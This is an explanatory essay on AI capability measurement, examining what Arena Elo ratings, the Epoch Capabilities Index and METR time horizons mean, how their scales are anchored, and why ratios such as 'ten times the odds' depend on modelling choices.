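If the Bradley–Terry formula held exactly, adding a new model would not change the odds between two models already on the leaderboard. It holds only approximately, so the fitted gaps depend on which comparisons the leaderboard counts and how much weight it gives them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records many such decisions. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to comparisons between models that appear often, so that new and retired models count equally. It also keeps using votes on models it no longer lists, because those votes contain information about the listed ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) objects that old comparisons stop representing present performance as users' prompts change and models are retired.

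The mix of prompts affects ratings much as the mix of questions affects percentages. In Arena's tables of 22 November 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 has 1,501 points for all text prompts and 1,540 for software. The two tables come from separate fits, so the 39-point difference does not show that Claude is better at software than at other subjects. Its distance from the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is more informative. Gemini leads by 26 points overall, or odds of 1.16 to 1, and by 9 points on software, or odds of 1.05 to 1.

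Voters also reward presentation. LMSYS (2024) added answer length and formatting features, such as headers, bold text and lists, to the rating model to separate their effect from that of content. After this correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The corrected and uncorrected ratings measure different things, so a ratio of odds from one does not apply to the other.

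People can also become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so voters had become stricter without changing which model they preferred. This is reassuring for ratings, which use only relative judgments, but for the same reason ratings cannot show whether users find any of the answers acceptable. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023, or odds of 3.5 to 1, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

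### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties. The usual remedy, borrowed from chess, is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a competing leaderboard, codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

Counting ties as half-wins changes what the odds mean. If the stronger of two models wins 46% of the votes between them, ties 34% and loses 20%, its score is 63%, which converts to odds of 1.7, even though it wins 2.3 times as often as it loses. A leaderboard that ignored ties would show a gap of about 145 points instead of 92.

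If "both are bad" counted as a tie, stricter voters would shrink the rating gaps. Suppose one model wins 70% of the decisive votes and there are no ordinary ties. It leads by 122 points if 15.5% of all votes are "both are bad", but by only 110 if 23.3% are. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a sample of ordinary chat sessions that it had converted into battles. These votes are all decisive, so adding them would tend to widen the gaps on a board that scores ties as half-wins.

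### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5

The two models that anchor the Epoch Capabilities Index both appear in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a table for hard prompts dated 16 October 2025. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 1449 points, and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1356. The gap of 93 points gives

10^(93/400) = 1.71

so GPT-5's odds against Claude are 1.7 to 1, or an expected score of 63%. The table's margins of error are 7 points for GPT-5 and 5 for Claude. If the errors are independent, the gap lies between about 84 and 102 points and the odds between 1.6 and 1.8.

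This calculation assumes that 400 points stand for a factor of ten, as in chess. Arena's explanation of its method leaves some doubt, because it writes the formula with a sigmoid function, which normally uses natural logarithms. If Arena multiplied natural-log coefficients by 400, 400 points would stand for a factor of only 2.7, and GPT-5's odds would be 1.26. The published margin of error, 7 points, suggests that Arena uses the chess convention. For a model with GPT-5's 10,174 votes and evenly matched opponents, statistical theory gives a margin of about 7 points under that convention and 16 under the other.

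By November 2026, GPT-5 had fallen to 113th place on Arena's overall table and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 239th. Those ranks mostly reflect how many newer models Arena had added, and they do not show whether the odds of one beating the other had changed.

### Do the odds really multiply?

Arena can no longer collect votes between its first models and its newest ones, so it has to connect them through models that met both. Arena reports that the average score of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. If the zero stayed in the same place, the newer models would have odds of up to 18 to 1 against the older ones. That figure relies on a rule built into the formula:

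π_A/π_C = (π_A/π_B) × (π_B/π_C)

If A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 3 to 1 against C, then A must have odds of 6 to 1 against C, or an 86% chance of winning.

This requirement is much stricter than transitivity, which here means only that A beats C more often than not. Suppose A wins 75% of its contests with C. The order A, B, C is still correct, and A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. But the odds are 3 to 1, half the 6 to 1 predicted from the other two pairs. A leaderboard can therefore rank every model correctly and still get the ratios wrong. Researchers can test the rule by holding back the direct votes between A and C, predicting them from the other votes, and comparing the prediction with the actual votes.

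Human preferences can fail even the weaker requirement. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which each slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Some participants consistently chose the larger prize when the gambles were similar, because the chances looked almost the same. But they chose the safer gamble when comparing the two ends of the series, where the difference in chances was obvious, so their choices formed a circle.

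Votes on language models could form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, even if every voter were consistent, because people ask for different things. This could happen if prompts were split equally among coding, writing and mathematics, even when the Bradley–Terry formula held perfectly within each subject.

| Subject | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
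| Coding | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Writing | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 1 | 9 |

A beats B on 75% of coding prompts, 10% of writing prompts and 75% of mathematics prompts, which averages 53%. By the same arithmetic, B beats C 53% of the time and C beats A 53% of the time. Fitting Elo ratings to all the votes would rate the three models equally and predict 50% for every pair. Those predictions are off by only about 3 percentage points, but the equal ratings don't show the large differences within each subject.

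### Test items as opponents

A contest does not need two players. When a model attempts a test question, the question can take the opponent's place, so that a right answer is a win for the model and a wrong one a win for the question. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed this idea into a theory of testing, which he published in 1960. If X is a person's ability and Y is a question's difficulty, then

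P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(Y − X))

The Rasch formula is Elo's formula in different units. Substituting X = S_A × ln(10)/400, and Y likewise for the question's rating, into the Rasch formula gives Elo's. One unit of Rasch ability equals about 174 Elo points and multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

The odds of a correct answer are e^X/e^Y. When we divide one person's odds on a question by another's, the question's difficulty cancels:

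(e^X₁/e^Y) / (e^X₂/e^Y) = e^(X₁ − X₂)

The ratio between two people's odds of answering correctly is the same on every question, whatever its difficulty. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. A gain of 2.3 units in ability multiplies the odds by ten on every question.

| Question | Success before | Success after | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 98.9% | 1.1 | 10 |
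| Medium | 50% | 90.9% | 1.8 | 10 |
| Hard | 10% | 52.6% | 5.3 | 10 |
| Very hard | 1% | 9.2% | 9.2 | 10 |

On such a test, "ten times the odds" holds for the two systems across all the questions. So, unlike the odds in the pupils' maths test, it does not depend on how many easy questions the designer included.

The Rasch formula assumes that the ratio of odds between two AI models is the same on every question, and researchers can check this against data. If the ratio is 10 on easy questions and 3 on hard ones, the formula does not fit. The ratio is constant only if success rises equally steeply with ability on every question. Statistical models that let the steepness vary, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does across benchmarks, therefore do not give a single ratio.

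### A thousand to one, a thousand times better?

Suppose one model beats another at programming contests with odds of a thousand to one. It has a thousand times the Bradley–Terry strength, but that strength is a number defined so that its ratios equal the odds. Someone could instead define skill as the cube root of strength and write

P(A beats B) = s_A³ / (s_A³ + s_B³)

This version predicts every result exactly as well as the original, but it gives the stronger model ten times the weaker model's skill rather than a thousand times. Nobody can therefore choose between the two definitions using only a record of wins and losses.

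Where performance can be measured separately, its ratio can be far smaller than the ratio of winning odds. Suppose two sprinters average 10.00 and 10.22 seconds over 100 metres, and their times vary independently from race to race with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds. The faster sprinter is only about 2% faster but wins about a thousand races for every loss. If the standard deviation were 0.20 seconds, the same average times would give odds of less than 4 to 1. Winning odds measure the gap in performance relative to its random variation.

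The rules of a game affect the odds in the same way, because they determine how much luck can cancel out. Suppose one player beats another in 60% of single games, and the games are independent.

| Format | Stronger player's chance | Odds | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game | 60% | 1.5 | 70 |
| Best of 3 | 65% | 1.8 | 106 |
| Best of 11 | 75% | 3.1 | 194 |
| Best of 101 | 98% | 46 | 666 |

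The players have the same skills in every row. Tennis resembles the longer formats because a match contains many points, while a single goal often decides a football match. Poker and backgammon leave more to chance than chess does. A 400-point rating gap means ten-to-one odds in all of these games, but not necessarily the same difference in skill.

With luck and error almost eliminated, the best chess engines practically never lose to people. If an engine won 1,000 games in a row against a human champion, a Bradley–Terry fit to those games alone would give it an infinitely higher rating, while a cautious statistician would conclude only that its odds of winning were probably above 300 to 1. Few chess players would call it infinitely better at chess. The engine finds moves that people miss, but it also goes unbeaten because losing at a high level usually takes a clear mistake, which people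 make and engines do not. Avoiding mistakes is an important part of chess skill, but not all of it.

The same lack of mistakes makes the odds between two engines too small. Most of their games from the normal starting position end in draws, so a better engine might win 2% and draw the rest. Since a draw counts as half a win, it scores 51% and leads by 7 Elo points. Organisers of engine tournaments therefore choose openings that give one side an advantage. If the better engine then wins 40% of the games, draws 50% and loses 10%, it leads by 108 points. The engines are the same in both cases, and chess players can reasonably disagree about which figure better reflects the engines' ability.

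Defenders of Elo ratings can reply that in a contest, winning is the ability in question. Calculation, memory of openings and judgment of positions matter in chess because they help players win. On this view, asking whether a player with better odds is really better at chess is like asking whether a runner with a faster time is really faster. The reply is convincing as a defense of ranking players by their odds. It also gives "ten times the odds" a clear meaning once the game, format and treatment of draws are specified, but it does not show that any other quantity is ten times greater.

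On Arena, GPT-5's odds of 1.7 to 1 are a good measure of how often visitors prefer its answers to another model's, but most people who use a language model are not comparing two answers. Someone who asks a model to fix a broken program needs to know whether the program will run, and odds of 1.7 to 1 are compatible with both models usually fixing it or both usually failing.

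## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a scale fixed by two models

Votes show which of two answers people prefer, but we need benchmarks to find out how often a model's programs run. Each benchmark separates models only over a limited range of ability, so the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale with a longer range. Its statistical model treats each benchmark as Rasch's theory treats a single question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes this statistical model, and Epoch AI applies it to new results as they come in.

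### From scores to capabilities

The model predicts the score of an AI model m on a benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the AI model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is the link function, the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score.

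| α(C − D) | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, where a benchmark's floor and ceiling hide differences between models. The middle is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard.

The formula lets us compare two models that haven't taken all the same benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 73% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is 1. It scores 27% on the harder one, which puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 2. Model Y has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is also 2. Y is one unit above X, and the formula predicts it would score 88% on the easier benchmark.

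In practice nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so a computer has to estimate everything at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which left about four fifths of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark without a score. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests and others from outside sources, which did not always test every model in the same way. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark with another.

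The computer uses these scores to estimate 255 numbers: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. It finds the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. The typical error is about 10 percentage points.

### Two choices the data leave open

The scores alone do not determine the 255 numbers. If we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, each difference C − D stays the same, and so does each predicted score. If we divide every capability and difficulty by 10 and multiply every slope by 10, the product α(C − D) stays the same too. We can therefore choose both the zero and the unit, as on an interval scale.

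Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. WinoGrande is a test of common-sense reasoning from 2019. A model with a capability of 0 is in the middle of WinoGrande's curve, so 0 does not mean that the model has no capability. The estimates changed little when the researchers used other benchmarks instead.

For the public index, Epoch AI instead stretches and shifts the raw values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch calls the scale arbitrary in its FAQ and says it may revisit these anchors, but they were still the same in November 2026.

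In the 2025 paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw value of 1.81, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. Two points determine a straight line, so the conversion for this fit is

index value ≈ 86.9 + 23.8 × C

WinoGrande's difficulty is zero on the paper's scale and about 87 on the public scale. Zero on the public scale corresponds to a raw capability of about −3.65, a point with no particular significance.

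### 46% or 15% more capable

The table adds GPT-4 to the two anchor models. The values in the last column come from the conversion above.

| | Paper's scale | Public scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 2.65 | 150 |
| GPT-5 divided by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.46 | 1.15 |
| Step from Claude to GPT-5, divided by step from GPT-4 to Claude | 4.0 | 4.0 |

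GPT-5 looks 46% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the paper's scale and 15% more capable on the public one, although both columns describe the same fit to the same scores. If Epoch had chosen 10 and 100 as the anchor values, GPT-5 would look ten times more capable, and GPT-4 would have a capability of −12.5. Every predicted score would still be the same, so none of these ratios is a finding about the models.

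The ratio in the last row is the same on every version of the scale. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is about four times the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though rounding in the published values alone means the ratio could be between 3.8 and 4.3. Ho and colleagues recommend comparisons of this kind. They use the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit because many researchers have used both models. By this measure, OpenAI's o1-mini is about half a jump above GPT-4. They also relate the raw values to METR's time horizons, which use a familiar unit.

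### No single odds ratio

We can turn a difference on the index into a ratio of odds, as with Elo ratings, but only for one benchmark at a time. If we treat a score as a probability of success, a model's odds are e^(α(C − D)). The two models are 0.84 raw units apart, so dividing GPT-5's odds by Claude's cancels the difficulty, D, and leaves e^(0.84α). This ratio still depends on α, the benchmark's slope.

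| Slope of the benchmark | GPT-5's odds divided by Claude's | GPT-5's expected score where Claude scores 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 84% |
| 2.74 | 10 | 91% |
| 3 | 12 | 93% |

So GPT-5's odds are ten times Claude's on a benchmark with a slope of 2.74, and the ratio is different at any other slope.

Even for a single benchmark, these odds describe the average score, not the chance of solving a given task. In the earlier Rasch example, a gain in ability multiplied the odds by ten on each of four questions, which ranged from easy to very hard. The average success rate rose from 38% to 63%, which multiplies the odds by only 2.8. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty can have a shallow slope even if each task sharply separates strong models from weak ones.

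### Where the equal steps come from

Epoch AI says that only differences between index values are meaningful, not the individual values. In its FAQ, it describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in the index.

The warning about single values follows from the arbitrary zero and unit, but the claim about equal steps depends on a further assumption, the logistic link function. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, this function counts a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% as one unit of capability each. If scores rose with capability in a straight line, the first gain in capability would be more than three times as large as the second.

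Ho and colleagues tried such a line, cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. The logistic curve did slightly better on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure for comparing statistical models, and the two predicted held-out scores about equally well. The data give no strong reason to prefer either, although the choice affects which gains count as equal.

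The disagreement probably matters less for the index as a whole than for any single benchmark. A model near the top of one benchmark is often near the middle of a harder one, where the logistic curve is almost straight. The disagreement matters more for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where most scores still lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this makes their fit overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks.

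Both versions share a stronger assumption, which is that every benchmark has the same curve apart from a shift and a stretch. To see how much depends on it, replace each capability C by x = e^C and each difficulty D by d = e^D. The formula becomes

score = x^α / (x^α + d^α)

and predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But GPT-4 now has a capability of 4.95, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.11 and GPT-5 14.15. The step from Claude to GPT-5 is 6.9 times the step from GPT-4 to Claude, where it used to be 4 times. No collection of benchmark scores, however large, can decide between C and x, because they never predict different scores.

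The index singles out C by requiring all the curves of score against capability to have the same shape. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, any other capability numbers that kept the models in the same order would fit equally well, and the index would be an ordinal scale.

Researchers can test part of the rule by converting models' scores on two benchmarks to log-odds and plotting one against the other. The rule implies that the models should lie on a straight line. If the line bends, the rule is wrong for that pair of benchmarks. A straight line would support the rule's predictions, but it would not show which of C and x measures capability in equal steps, because both give the same predictions.

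Epoch defends the formula mostly on practical grounds. Ho and colleagues chose it for its simplicity, and they point out that it gives plausible rankings and predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. They concede that it is unclear what a capability of 3 means, but note that many uses of the scores do not require an answer. This is a fair defence of the index as a summary of benchmark results, but it does not support treating the scale's steps as equal, because plausible rankings are evidence only for the models' order.

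People's impressions test more directly whether equal steps are equally impressive, and the one example in the paper suggests that they are not. In a fit that included older models, an early version of GPT-3 had a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 had 1.62 and GPT-5 had 2.61. By these estimates, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet Ho and colleagues report that many people found it less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress look gradual, and they warn that the estimates for old models rest on few scores. Both explanations are plausible, but if people's reactions do not count as evidence, it is hard to say what observation would show that two steps were not equally impressive.

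### Why old scores move

Epoch fits all the data together, so a new score for one model can change the values of others. The new score may change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and therefore the estimated capability of every model tested on it.

The fit with older models shows the size of the effect. Ho and colleagues added about 100 scores from before 2023 and kept WinoGrande as the anchor.

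| Model | Main fit | With older scores added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 2.61 |

The order is the same in both columns. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank by 6%, from 1.05 to 0.99, although nobody had retested either model.

The public scale fixes the scores of the two anchor models, so new evidence about either anchor changes the other models' scores instead. Suppose a future model has a raw capability of 3.49, which is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gives it an index value of 170. If new tests lower GPT-5's raw value from 2.65 to 2.61 and change nothing else, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the future model rises to 172. The effect is larger for models further from the anchors, and new models are further from them every year.

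Index values therefore need a date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses a copy of the index frozen in April 2026. In that copy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, almost the same as GPT-5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw value in the 2025 paper converts to 139.8, about two points lower than its score in the frozen copy. Newer data may account for the difference, or the two figures may refer to different reasoning settings.

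### One number for many skills

The formula gives each model a single capability, an assumption that Epoch AI calls "over-simplified" in a post about the paper. If the assumption held exactly, the gaps between predicted and actual scores would be random, but Ho and colleagues found patterns in them. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch analyzed nearly the same data and found that two patterns accounted for most of the variation in scores. One was general capability. The other, which he called "Claudiness," combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

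Because benchmark scores reflect several skills, a model's index value depends partly on which benchmarks Epoch includes. If someone split one coding benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, it would count for about twice as much, and models that do well on it would tend to rise even though their answers hadn't changed. This happens because the fit uses one average score per benchmark. Ho and colleagues would have preferred results for individual questions, but these are unpublished for many benchmarks.

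They tested how much the selection of benchmarks matters by dropping some at random, 100 times. In the full data, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the public scale. In 95% of the random selections, the figure was between 0.43 and 0.64, so it is moderately stable. But benchmark makers do not choose what to test at random, and a general shift towards coding and mathematics would affect nearly all the random selections in the same way.

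Training for the tests could also raise scores without a matching gain in capability. To check for this, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks into those on which at least one large AI company had reported results and those on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about 3 points on the public scale. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result is not statistically significant. With only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

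Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. According to the Epoch AI FAQ, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. These indices show some differences that are not visible in a single number, but they have the same arbitrary zero and unit.

A larger collection of results suggests that the differences go further. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) gathered 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks for AI agents, models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. The single pattern that best explained how the benchmarks ranked the models accounted for only 25% to 34% of the variation, depending on how many models a benchmark had to cover to be included. When they grouped the benchmarks into five kinds of work, one pattern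 accounted for 55%.

These percentages probably understate what the benchmarks have in common. Most models had scores for few of the benchmarks, and Krsteski and colleagues replaced each missing score with the average for that benchmark, which weakens the correlations between benchmarks. Still, a single ranking clearly loses some information.

### Checks on other scales

A claim that depends on the peculiarities of one scale may not hold on another. Krsteski and colleagues used their records to check Epoch's ranking of models. They fitted a Rasch model to the results on individual tasks to estimate each AI model's ability, then compared the resulting ranking with Epoch's for the 74 models on both lists. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was 0.85 for coding and 0.84 for mathematics.

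If abilities on both scales roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.84 means that the two scales put about 82% of all pairs of models in the same order. That is good agreement for scales built from different kinds of data, but the scales are not independent, because at least six benchmarks in the 2025 paper, including SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a test of computer use, are also in Messier. A rank correlation also cannot be used to test whether the steps are equal, because it would still be 0.84 if Epoch replaced every value C by e^C.

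Gringras and Salahshoor used the index to measure how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best models available at the time. They found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and could calculate the lag for 12,668 of them. The median lag was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. They interpret only differences between models, never single values. They describe the median lag as about 1.3 times the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, which is a comparison that an interval scale supports.

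Gringras and Salahshoor then repeated the analysis with Arena's ratings and the Artificial Analysis index. On all three scales the median paper lagged behind, and the lag grew from year to year. The size of the lag was much less certain. Most papers do not say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median lag on Epoch's index would be 14.84 points with no delay and 3.83 points with a delay of a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, it was 3.52 points.

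The agreement between the three scales matters more for showing that the lag is growing than for showing that it exists. We can tell that a paper tested a weaker model than the best one available just from the order of the two models, but to tell whether the lag is growing, we have to compare two differences. Suppose papers move from models at 120 to models at 130, while the best model moves from 130 to 145. The lag grows from 10 points to 15. If we relabel 120, 130 and 145 as 0, 10 and 15, the order stays the same, but the lag shrinks from 10 to 5. Since all three scales show the lag growing, a distortion could have reversed the trend in this way only if all three shared it. They might, since two of them combine benchmarks of similar kinds.

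The audit also contains a case in which the size of steps seems to differ between two scales. For 4,014 papers, Gringras and Salahshoor measured the distance between the tested model and a stronger one the same company had released at about the same time. In 2,588 of them the two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the median, 12.63 points, is the distance between those two. On Arena's scale the median is 112 rating points, presumably for the same pair.

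| Step | Epoch's index | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 | 12.6 | 112 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 20 | 93 |
| Second step divided by first | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The second step is larger than the first on Epoch's index but smaller on Arena's ratings. This reversal is only suggestive, because the 93 points come from LMArena's October 2025 table for hard prompts, and the audit may have used ratings for a different mix of prompts. Both scales put GPT-4 above GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

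## METR's time horizons: capability in minutes of human work

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI capability in minutes of human work, a unit that has meaning outside its own scale, unlike a point on Epoch's index or on Arena. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and then estimates how long a task can be before an AI model fails half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) named this length the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

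### From test results to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a professional a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. The version of the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks.

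A model typically attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then finds the values of h and β that best fit the results in

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the model's probability of success, σ is the logistic function and log is the natural logarithm. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the horizon. The slope, β, sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer.

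Epoch's formula has almost the same form, but Epoch has to infer each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Durations form a ratio scale, so "ten times the horizon" means the same thing in any unit of time.

The two models that anchor Epoch's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5, differ in time horizon by a factor of 7.4. A copy of METR's original results in *AI Doubling Rate*, a page of course material, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a horizon of 18.7 minutes. GPT-5's horizon on the same tasks is 138 minutes.

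GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes on the 228 tasks of the newer version. That is 11.4 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 18.7 minutes, but the 18.7 comes from the older set of tasks, and the choice of tasks can change ratios a great deal. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times the original GPT-4's on the old set and is 61 times on the new one, because GPT-4's estimate fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes while GPT-5's rose. METR's table comparing the two versions omits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-5's ratio to it might also be higher on the new tasks.

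### What a tenfold horizon does to the odds

METR's formula converts a ratio of horizons into a ratio of odds. A model's odds of success on a task of length t are

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

If models A and B have the same slope, dividing A's odds by B's cancels the length of the task:

odds of A / odds of B = (h_A/h_B)^β

A tenfold horizon therefore multiplies the odds on every task by 10^β.

The slope follows from any two horizons of the same model. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at first had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, so

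(289/27)^β = 4

β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.58

With this slope, a horizon ten times as long multiplies the odds of success by about 3.8. Multiplying the odds by ten would take a horizon about 50 times as long.

Opus 4.5 has an unusually shallow slope. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of earlier models were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies slopes between 0.77 and 1. At those slopes, a model with a horizon ten times as long has 6 to 10 times the odds of success on the same task. If GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a slope of 0.58, GPT-5's odds of success on a METR task would be about 3.2 times Sonnet's, rising to 7.4 times if both had a slope of 1.

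The shape of the curve relating an agent's success rate to task length also matters. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a curve on which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. The agent's chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed number of minutes.

| Success before a tenfold rise in the horizon | After, with β = 0.58 | After, with β = 1 | After, with a constant failure rate |
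|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 53% | 79% |
| 50% | 79% | 91% | 93% |
| 80% | 94% | 98% | 98% |

METR's standard method gives each model its own slope, so the ratio of odds between two models changes with task length. A common slope for all models seems better. When METR compared about a dozen curves, the one with a common slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reached the same result and started from the common slope.

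Nguyen and Fithian then dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They fitted a flexible rising curve instead, the same one for all 26 models. This curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. A model that can do 3-minute tasks needs little improvement to do 30-minute ones, but the next tenfold step, to 5 hours, takes much more. The flexible curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures they tried, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

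Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon of 18.7 minutes is also in the range where the success rate hardly changes with task length. In that range, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon, so the ratio of 7.4 is less certain than it appears from the two horizons.

A model's chance of success on a particular task as long as its 50% horizon can also be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time clearly leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model.

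### Whose minutes?

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to measure how long the tasks take people. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally worked with the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts at the original tasks, totalling 2,529 hours.

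METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in their successful attempts. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that using ordinary averages would raise the measured times by about 25%.

The time estimates exclude failed attempts, although only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Someone who gives up after three hours would probably have needed longer than that to finish, so including failures would raise the estimates for many tasks. Kwa leaves them out on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

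METR relies on expert estimates for tasks that have no usable human times, which Nguyen and Fithian put at 29% of the 228 tasks. Estimates are most common for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times.

The people METR hired were also new to the code they worked on. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with a few real problems from METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did, so a job that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. METR therefore recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer.

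If maintainers were faster by the same factor on every task, switching to their times would divide every horizon by that factor and leave the ratios between horizons unchanged. If they were always five times as fast, for example, horizons of 10 and 100 minutes would become 2 and 20 minutes, and the second would still be ten times the first. The doubling time would also stay the same.

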